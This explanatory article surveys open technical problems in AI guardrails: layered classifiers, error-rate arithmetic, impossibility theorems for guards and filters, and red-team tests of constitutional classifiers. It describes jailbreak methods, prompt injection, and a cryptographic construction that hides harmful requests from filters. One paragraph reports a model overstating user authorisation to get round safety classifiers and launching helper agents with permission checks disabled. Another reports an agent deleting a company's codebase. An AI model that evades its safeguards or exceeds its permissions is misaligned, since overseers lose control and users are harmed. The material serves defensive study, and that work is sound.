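# Unsolved technical problems in AI guardrails and the research funding they would require

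## What AI guardrails are and what it would mean for them to be reliable

An AI guardrail (or safeguard) is any technical measure that keeps an AI system from producing forbidden outputs or taking forbidden actions. Most systems that need guardrails run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many now also work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and taking a series of steps towards a goal. The developer sets a policy that defines what the system must not do. A typical policy forbids help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers. For an agent, it also forbids actions nobody asked for, such as deleting a customer's files.

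Programmers can leave a function that nobody should have out of ordinary software, but they can't do this with a language model, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights that training adjusts. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that short code patches cannot make such a system free of errors. Useful and dangerous knowledge also overlap, because anyone who makes a live vaccine, for example, has to grow the pathogen it protects against. Developers therefore train the model to refuse and surround it with checks. These measures stop a great deal, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that developers still cannot fully prevent models from giving even plainly criminal instructions.

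### One request through the layers

A user might give a coding agent a company's source code and ask it to find the security holes and write a program that exploits them. Anthropic has published a policy on such requests for its model Claude Fable 5. The policy prohibits malware outright. Writing an exploit counts as "high-risk dual use". Security professionals do it in authorised tests, but criminals also do it, and Anthropic intends to block it until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate. Finding a flaw that other tools can also find is "low-risk dual use", which Anthropic often allows, and fixing a known flaw is benign. The user's request may therefore combine a task that Anthropic often allows with one it intends to block.

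Safety training, the earliest layer, happens before release. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers also write attacks that draw out forbidden answers and train the model to refuse them. A well-trained model might list the security holes in a program but decline to write code that exploits them. Safety training needs examples of a failure to correct it, so it tends to lag behind new attacks.

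An input classifier checks requests without relying on the model to refuse. A classifier is a separate model, or a probe that reads the main model's internal state, that labels text as allowed or forbidden. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that also surveys how leading laboratories screen their traffic, describes several designs. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content, generates synthetic examples from it and trains its classifiers on those. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models. A probe needs little extra compute because it reuses activations, the numbers the model already computes while processing the request. To screen for biological misuse, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to identify the topic and then a reasoning model to decide whether the user may see the response.

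An innocent-looking request can lead to a forbidden answer, so an output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic's version updates the score with each token and halts the reply when the score crosses a threshold. Systems vary in how they respond when a classifier is triggered. On Fable 5, a request that triggers the biology classifier goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

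If the agent gets past all this, it starts opening files, running commands and perhaps connecting to a server. A monitor is a program that watches those steps, or the model's written reasoning, and can raise an alarm or stop the run. OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by its GPT-6 Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, and *Exstill* notes that this takes significant computing power.

Account-level checks use information beyond a single request, such as the user's other conversations or identity. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an older car, and in another which wires to touch together to start it. A mechanic could ask either question. Only a check that compares conversations can connect the two, and the developer can then close the account. Identity checks can also allow looser rules for some users.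 For example, Anthropic's verification programme gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards.

Safety engineers call such an arrangement defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, drew it as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. The arithmetic is easy as long as the holes have nothing to do with one another. If layer *i* detects a certain kind of forbidden request with probability *d*ᵢ, the share that slips past all *n* layers is

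(1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₙ).

Three guardrail layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their misses were independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this formula and then explains why real systems do worse. An input that fools a model will also fool a judge model from the same provider. If the input classifier cannot parse Telugu (an Indian language) written in another script, the output classifier probably cannot either. In the extreme case, all three layers miss the same tenth of requests, and the combined miss rate is still one in ten, a hundred times the rate given by the formula. Adding layers also increases wrongful blocks. Two independent classifiers that each block 0.1% of legitimate requests together block about 0.2%.

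### Three sources of trouble

The exploit request came from a user who wanted forbidden help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and the person writing it can study each refusal and try again.

Attacks can also come from a third party who never interacts with the system directly. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a source code comment, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The user may be the victim, and a classifier that checks only what the user typed will miss the attack.

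An AI system can cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, one of the incidents that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) cites in support of confining agents to restricted environments. A model can also act against the guardrails themselves. In the system card for its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic reported that monitoring of internal use had caught the model working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very occasionally launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, but if a model produced ten million completions a day, that rate could still mean up to a thousand cases daily.

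A layer that works against one of these sources may do nothing against another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models each layer with a separate detection rate for each kind of request, and many of the rates are zero. In its worked example, access controls catch 98% of attempts to retrieve data without authorisation and none of the other kinds of attack. A design in which one model reads untrusted text and only another can act catches 90% of injected instructions and nothing else. These rates are assumed, but they show how a system with five layers can have only one that works against a particular threat.

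### Two kinds of error

A guardrail can allow something forbidden, which is a miss or false negative, or block something permitted, which is a false positive. A false positive on a legitimate request is called a false refusal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms under-enforcement for misses and over-enforcement for false positives.

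Moving a classifier's threshold lets the developer block fewer harmless requests at the expense of missing more harmful ones, or the reverse. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, and it made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's constitution and retraining the classifier, the company cut biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests.

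Better training can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI reported in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones. For the biology update, Anthropic gave a figure for the fallbacks it had removed but not for misses. It said only that it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

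False positives matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Permitted | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All requests | about 10,100 | about 9,989,900 | 10,000,000 |

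The classifier raises about 10,100 alarms a day, and about 1% of them are real. If every alarm blocks a request, about 10,000 legitimate requests fail each day. If every alarm goes to a human reviewer who needs five minutes, the service needs more than 100 people working eight-hour days. Reviewers who read almost nothing but harmless requests stop paying attention, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues asked for detectors that combine a high catch rate with few false alarms. Catching the hundredth harmful request would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

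A second classifier can remove most of the false alarms. If a slower and more expensive model with the same error rates rechecks only the 10,100 flagged requests, it will flag about 98 harmful ones and 10 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the remaining alarms are correct. This second check misses one more harmful request, and the expensive model has to run on only a thousandth of the traffic. But this again assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. The harmless requests that reach the second classifier are those the first misclassified as harmful, so the second's false-positive rate on them will probably be well above 0.1%.

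### What a claim of reliability has to state

The 99% in this example is an average over a set of harmful requests, whereas worst-case robustness is how well the safeguard holds against the most damaging input. Someone who finds a wording that the classifier misses can use it every time, and the classifier will then catch none of that person's requests, even though its average is still 99%.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A defence that stops 93% of attempts, each independent of the last, will fail against about half of the attackers who try ten times, since the chance of stopping all ten attempts is 0.93^10, or about 0.48. In prompt injection tests that developers reported for models released up to August 2025, attackers with ten tries did succeed about half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 safety report. Some newer safeguards take far more effort to beat,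 but a single percentage is still hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had.

A claim that a guardrail is reliable therefore needs a stated policy, an error rate, a pattern of use and an adversary.

The policy has to come first because it determines what counts as an error, and it can change. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so what the policy prohibits changes whenever those models improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to reveal the flaw then would have been serious, but the same output today would not help an attacker because every scanner detects the flaw.

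Error rates are often missing from developers' public commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks, using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The documents often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and their actual practice may be better or worse. Still, outsiders cannot check whether a guardrail is good enough without a stated standard.

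The same classifier can give different results depending on how people use the system. If one request in a thousand were harmful, instead of one in 100,000, about half of the alarms in the example would be real. Results also vary by language, so a miss rate measured in English does not apply to Telugu.

A claim that a guardrail is reliable should also specify how many attempts the attacker gets, how much skill and money the attacker has, and whether the attacker can study the defence. A usable claim might be that, under the policy in force on a certain date, fewer than one forbidden request in 1,000 gets an answer and fewer than one permitted request in 10,000 gets blocked, in current English-language traffic, against attackers who have a month and ordinary user accounts. Evidence for that claim would not support the same numbers for a different language or a more patient attacker.

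### How researchers came to list the open problems

Most of these difficulties predate today's chatbots and agents. In 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, Hendrycks and colleagues at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI described four problems they considered ready for research. Robustness meant withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring meant detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment meant getting models to pursue human values that are hard to specify, and systemic safety meant using machine learning to address wider hazards such as cyberattacks.

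Many of the examples came from driving, vision and games. A self-driving car, for example, has to cope with a stop sign printed on a shirt. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a short summary for general readers, described a program that scored well in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Today's guardrails involve several categories from the old list: jailbreaks are a robustness problem, classifiers are a form of monitoring, and safety training belongs to alignment.

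Later agendas are organized by the stages of a system's life. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides research into three areas: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. It resulted from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries in Singapore in April 2025. Guardrails are hard to place in these areas. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons counts as control if "system" means only the language model, but as development if the system includes the filter.

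The 2026 edition added a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents over the previous year had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It classifies defining acceptable behaviour as a specification problem, jailbreaks as a robustness problem, and monitors as part of control. Bengio and colleagues also wrote there that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Research funding cannot fix a failure to use these methods.

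Ziosi and colleagues base their own list on this distinction. They sort open problems into those where scientists lack a consensus, those where AI practice fits badly with established risk management, and those where organisations fail to carry out an agreed method. The first group includes how to steer a model's behaviour reliably. The second includes how to keep guardrail rules matched to real risks while models and their uses change quickly. Established practice in safety engineering is to prefer a product that is safe by design to one that depends on protective devices, since such devices can fail or people can get around them. Most of the layers around a language model are protective devices.

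## What mathematical results rule out, and what they leave possible

A guardrail can fail because of a defect, which engineers can usually find and repair, but it can also fail because no computer program could do its job, or do it fast enough. Since 2025, several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove where these limits lie. Their theorems depend on assumptions about the model, the filter and the policy, and real systems fit some of these assumptions much better than others.

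### When an exact guard exists

A theorem by Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, covers guards of every design. It needs a few definitions. A generator is a program that turns a prompt and a seed (the random numbers used to choose the model's words) into a finite string of text. It is full if every possible string is its output for some prompt and seed. A policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always returns a verdict of block or pass. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking everything, as is permissiveness alone by passing everything.

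A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any string, always finish, and correctly report whether the policy forbids it. Amer and colleagues proved that for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the policy is decidable. A guard can run the deciding algorithm on each output and block whatever the policy forbids, so an exact guard exists.
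2. Now suppose instead that someone has an exact guard, and pick any string. The generator is full, so some prompt and seed produce that string, and a computer can find them by trying every pair in order.
3. Give the guard that prompt and that string. Its verdict is correct, because the guard is exact.
4. Steps 2 and 3 work for every string and always finish. Together they are an algorithm that decides the policy.

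If no algorithm decides the policy, no amount of funding can produce an exact guard, even if the guard is a language model. Every guard for such a policy errs on infinitely many outputs, because if it gave only 40 wrong verdicts, its builders could make it exact by adding a table of 40 corrections. A sound guard, which lets no forbidden output through, must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. For every guard that makes random choices, there is still some output that it misjudges with a probability of at least one half.

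### Banned phrases and running programs

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy. A simple program can read an output once and determine whether it contains any of the phrases. The program makes no errors, even though infinitely many strings contain a banned phrase. But such a list is rarely what a developer wants, because it blocks a news report that quotes one of the phrases and allows dangerous instructions that are reworded to avoid them.

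The property "this program never does harm when run" is closer to what a developer wants, but it is undecidable. Suppose "harm" means one specific action, such as opening a safe. For any computation, someone could write a program that runs the computation and then opens the safe. This program does harm exactly when the computation finishes, so a guard that judged all such programs correctly could tell, for every computation, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. If a perfect predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, which would make the prediction wrong.

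A program whose safety is hard to prove can look ordinary. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is a few lines long and anyone can read it. The safe stays locked only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any realistic test run.

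Rice's theorem (1953), which generalises the halting problem, shows that no algorithm can decide from a program's code whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The original theorem covers properties of the results that programs return. A program can wipe a disk without returning anything, so Amer and colleagues proved a version that covers the actions programs perform. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a guardrail placed between an agent and the computer it uses. It adds that a finite blacklist will always miss some dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many.

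If a program opens the safe, running it for long enough will prove that it is harmful. But a million uneventful steps don't prove that a program is harmless, since the next step may open the safe. Pérez-Acle proved that for two other requirements, confidentiality and responsiveness, no method can confirm all the compliant programs, and none can confirm all the violators. He defines confidentiality as publishing the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives. Two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and when one of them pauses, an observer cannot tell whether it has ended or is merely slow. Responsiveness means that every request eventually gets an answer.

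*The Two Boundaries* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no content filter can determine in general whether an output breaks a rule about meaning. This is right for outputs that are programs, but it does not follow for prose, because a paragraph of advice has no behaviour until someone acts on it. Amer and colleagues extend their result to messages, but only for an idealised recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they state that it is not a theorem about persuasion. A computer running a coding agent's output is fairly close to this recipient, unlike a person reading a chatbot's reply. The chatbot case also has a more basic difficulty, which is that there is no definite set of strings for an algorithm to decide until someone specifies exactly which replies are harmful.

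### Monitors and actions

A guard checks a program before it runs, while a monitor watches the program's actions and can stop it at any point. A monitor's rule is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and once a program breaks the rule, no later action can undo the violation. An exact monitor stops a program just before its first violation and never interferes with permitted actions. Amer and colleagues proved that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence of actions breaks the rule.

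This condition is much easier to meet. To judge the Goldbach program, a guard would have to determine whether it will ever open the safe. A monitor only has to detect the command to open the safe and refuse it. If the program finds a counterexample, the monitor blocks the command; otherwise, the program searches forever and does no harm. A monitor can therefore exactly enforce a prohibition that is undecidable for a guard. For this reason, Amer and colleagues would rather stop harmful actions when an agent attempts them than predict harm from what the agent has written.

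The monitor's guarantee holds only if someone lists the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. How well real agents meet these conditions is a practical question outside the theorem's scope. A list of actions also fails when the harm lies in content. A monitor can observe an agent sending an email, but whether the email is fraudulent depends on its text. If a policy forbids delivering certain strings, and whether a string is forbidden is undecidable, no exact monitor exists. The same problem arises when a program writes a harmful file through individually ordinary operations. If the file later causes an action on another machine, a monitor on that machine can still stop the action.

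This kind of monitor watches a single run of a program, so it cannot check rules that compare runs. Confidentiality in Pérez-Acle's sense is one such rule, because it compares what a program publishes under two different secrets.

### Limits on length and time

Every real model stops at some maximum length, so it is not a full generator and the theorem on guards does not apply to it. Its forbidden outputs form a finite set, so in principle a guard could look up each output in a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. A much smaller exact guard may exist for a particular system, and the theorem does not show that it would require a lot of computation. But no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit, because such an algorithm would decide the original policy.

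Limiting the length of a program does not limit how long it runs, as the Goldbach example shows. A time limit helps more. If programs may run for at most an hour, a checker can run each one for an hour in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right needs about as long as the time limit on some programs, up to a constant factor. If a checker were faster, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Limiting memory helps little. A program with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and in the worst case a checker may need a comparable number of steps.

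A faster check is still possible if it may sometimes abstain. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It can leave out the rest. Developers can also restrict the programs an agent writes. If every program has to finish within a number of steps that can be computed from its code, running it will settle whether it does harm.

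### What the theorems imply about error rates

A guard can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong about only a tiny share of what a system produces. Amer and colleagues show this using a finite set of outputs that accounts for more than 99.9% of a service's traffic. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a thousand. Such a guard exists for every policy, decidable or not, but there is no general method of building it, because someone has to know which outputs in the set the policy permits.

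Typical programs also seem to be much easier to judge than the ones in the proofs. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs written to defeat a checker. A short test usually gave the right answer on the random programs, and the difficulty came from the ones written to defeat the checker.

That is reassuring only for services that nobody attacks. Amer and colleagues put a lower bound on the expected loss per use when some users are adversaries:

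expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ is the probability that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. Suppose that one use in 100,000 is hostile, half of those attempts succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, however low the guard's average error. The theorem does not supply these values, so they have to be measured. The bound also holds for decidable policies.

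The same paper concludes that if a regulation requires a system never to output X, and defines X by its meaning or effect, no inspection of outputs can be relied on to meet that requirement exactly. It recommends that the regulation set a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. It also argues that blocking more is not automatically safer, since a filter could withhold a warning or security research that someone needs to deal with a danger. The theorem does not show that any actual filter has done so.

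### Filters that compute less than the model

A policy can be decidable and still take too long to check. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied this problem with tools from cryptography. They make four main assumptions:

- The filter does not see the model's weights, although its builders can try out prompts on the model while they train it.
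- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, and these are very varied.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a message that its author can lock quickly but that anyone else can open only after a long computation. The standard version uses repeated squaring. In a toy example, the author picks the primes 7 and 11 and publishes their product, 77. The solver must start from 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do all ten squarings in order. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but the author, who knows the primes, can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but with primes hundreds of digits long and a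 billion squarings, cryptographers know of no way for an ordinary computer to skip ahead. Extra processors don't help because each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts that get harmful answers from the model and that no significantly faster filter can tell from the innocent ones. Text generators use random numbers to vary what they write. In the proof, the adversarial source replaces these numbers with a puzzle that hides a harmful request. The puzzle looks like random noise until someone solves it, so the resulting prompt looks like an innocent one. The model in the proof has a special mode in which it recovers the puzzle, solves it and answers the request. The filter doesn't have time to do this, and it couldn't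 block these prompts without also blocking innocent ones.

An output filter sees the model's answer in the open, and Ball and colleagues concede that building one is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem on output filters concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. It covers even filters that use more computation than the model, provided the computation is feasible by the usual standards of cryptography. It also assumes a measure of harm that represents what eventually happens in the world and that neither the model nor the filter can consult while running. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which recasts the proof in a different framework, makes explicit that the construction replaces the measure of harm as well as the model. The theorem therefore establishes that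 there can be harms no efficient filter will detect, but not that bomb instructions are among them.

### How far the cryptographic result reaches

Popular accounts have stated the result very broadly. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) applies it to any filter-based system and any future technology. Gluch, one of the authors, was more careful in an April 2026 lecture at MIT. According to Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes, *Lecture 18* (2026), the theorem does not show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. The model in the proof is a wrapper that someone would have to build around an existing model. A fixed, honestly trained model might not have the wrapper's special mode.

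Ball and colleagues accept that their model may look contrived. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, answers this objection well by pointing out that an outside body may have to impose a filter on models whose weights it cannot inspect. Such a filter has to work whatever is inside the model, so a single counterexample is enough to rule out a general guarantee. The earlier version also noted that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Quanta Magazine reported that a later attack based on the idea behind the theorem got past the filters of some commercial models. The attack is evidence about those particular filters, but it also makes the theorem harder to dismiss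 as a curiosity.

The formal theorem in Marinov and Fitzgerald applies only to filters that are much weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues observe that guard models are usually far smaller than the models they protect, and give the example of Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, but the theorem requires a larger gap than this suggests. If the model needs *t* steps per token, the theorem covers filters that need fewer than about *t*^ε, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. For example, if *t* is 10¹² and ε is one half, it covers filters that take fewer than a million steps in sequence. A filter with a hundredth of the model's running time could take ten billion, so the theorem as stated would not apply to it.

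The theorem on input filters doesn't apply to a guard as powerful as the model. Gluch sets this case aside for several reasons. People could use the trusted guard in place of the untrusted model, and the guard would have its own alignment problem. It is also hard to prove anything about such a guard without knowing how the model works inside, and inputs designed to fool the guard might still succeed. Ball and colleagues raise the first of these objections to the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, which would make predictions without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for agents. They ask why anyone would use the agent if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent it checks. One possible reply is that a system built only to predict can't do an agent's work, so both are useful, but the objection about alignment is harder to answer.

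Cost is a more immediate obstacle, since running a second model of equal size on every request would roughly double the computation. Developers save money by sending only suspicious requests to an expensive checker, but this leaves the weakness the theorem describes, because a request that looks innocent to the cheap filter never reaches the expensive one. The theorem does not cover probes that read the model's internal state, because it assumes a filter with no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires such access.

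The 2026 version also concludes that resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. The proof compares the computation that a filter and a model use while running, in the worst case, and has no bearing on how a company or government should divide its research money.

Experiments can show how filters behave with more computation but can't establish a permanent limit. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested a range of models and filters on adversarial prompts. The rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more computation but levelled off above zero in every case, though a better filter might reach a lower rate.

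### The argument from Gödel

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will get through. Vassilev bases it on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust.

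Vassilev's proof establishes a narrower result, which concerns the statement that every program that prints a forbidden prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits. When *n* is large, this statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but no checker can prove it for any of them. A guard only has to determine whether the policy forbids a prompt, which doesn't require proving this statement. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing a word from a short list forbids infinitely many prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies, yet a simple program catches all of them. His version for models with a limited prompt length has the same gap.

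NIST's practical advice is sound even without the proof. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new exploit require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev notes that his proof gives no method for finding a prompt that gets past a guardrail. The decidability theorems don't give one either, so none of these results can be used to estimate how much effort an attacker would need against a particular system.

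## Resisting people who search for a way through

Developers and governments measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard by having testers, known as red-teamers, attack the system and report what gets through. Over the past two years, red-teamers have needed much longer to break the best defences, but skilled attackers with enough time have usually succeeded.

### Why a good average does not stop a chosen input

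Safety-trained models and classifiers both learn the boundary between allowed and forbidden text from examples, which cover very little of what a user could type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token messages, while a trillion training examples is only 10¹². Most of the possible messages are gibberish, but there are still too many meaningful ones to test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and counted more than 100 million valid combinations.

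Further training improves a safeguard mainly on the kinds of input covered by its training examples, so it can lower the average miss rate and still leave some inputs that get through. An attacker needs only one such input and can search for it after the developer has finalized the safeguard.

Attackers also learn from their failures. If an attack works only when 20 yes-or-no choices are all right, someone guessing blindly has about a million combinations to try. If they could tell from each refusal whether their latest change had helped, they would need only about 20 tries. Real safeguards reveal far less, but an adaptive attacker, who studies one defence and adjusts the attack until it works, can use even a little information from each attempt. Tests that use only static attacks, which are fixed in advance, therefore overstate the protection against adaptive attackers.

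### Safety training and adversarial training

Safety training adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, since it needs no extra program, but by itself it stops few well-made attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested machine-written jailbreaks on a Claude model protected only by its safety training, and the model refused 14% of them. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks of the time, so the result applies to hard cases, not everyday requests.

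One explanation is that safety training can be shallow, meaning that the model's refusals depend on superficial features of a request. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found evidence of this in a paper that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his blog. When they reworded a set of attacks in a way that human readers would hardly notice, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A model that judged the requests by their meaning should have treated the two versions about the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, also reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from a model whose weights are public.

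More capable models are not much better at resisting attacks. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their robustness in a public attack competition. The test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands messages that a weaker monitor cannot.

Adversarial training tries to find the gaps before an attacker does. In its standard form, the developer looks for model weights θ that minimise

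average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is the right response to it, and A(x) is the set of variations of x an attacker could make. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's response gets worse. At each step, the developer searches for the variation the model handles worst, then adjusts the weights so that the model handles it properly.

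Searching for attacks to train on makes training much more expensive, and for text the search is always incomplete because nobody can try every variation of a paragraph. The model becomes robust to the attacks the search can find, but a better attacker may find others. Training on attacks can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble them, so developers have to add harmless examples.

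Sharma and colleagues used a related method to train classifiers. They gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, had it write new attacks, and included these in the training data. This widens the range of attacks the classifiers learn from, but the method starts from techniques somebody has already described.

### Classifiers on the input and the output

Constitutional Classifiers, a system by Sharma and colleagues, uses one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's reply. Anthropic trains both on synthetic examples generated from its constitution. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples to produce more, and add harmless requests to limit false refusals. The output classifier learns to predict, from the words so far, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the policy changes, the developers can edit the constitution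 and generate new training data.

In the first big test, which used a prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, with up to $15,000 on offer. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One person seemed to have done it, but only because an engineering mistake let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

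Participants did extract some harmful information, and Willison objected that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter target of a universal jailbreak because a novice building a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. That is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the worst case, but Willison's point also holds, since an expert might need only one answer.

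The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused far fewer, but it did not undergo the 3,000 hours of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

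In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with it. For five days nobody got past the safeguards on all eight questions. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because they got automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In normal service the company could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, people who could adapt their attacks took less than a week to beat a defence that blocked over 95% of static attacks.

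### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing of the older design found successful attacks in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. The design missed them because its input classifier checked only the prompt and its output classifier checked only the reply. The researchers replaced both with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt that produced it.

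Attacks that got past the old classifiers also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions dropped from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Developers can't rely on this decline, however. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

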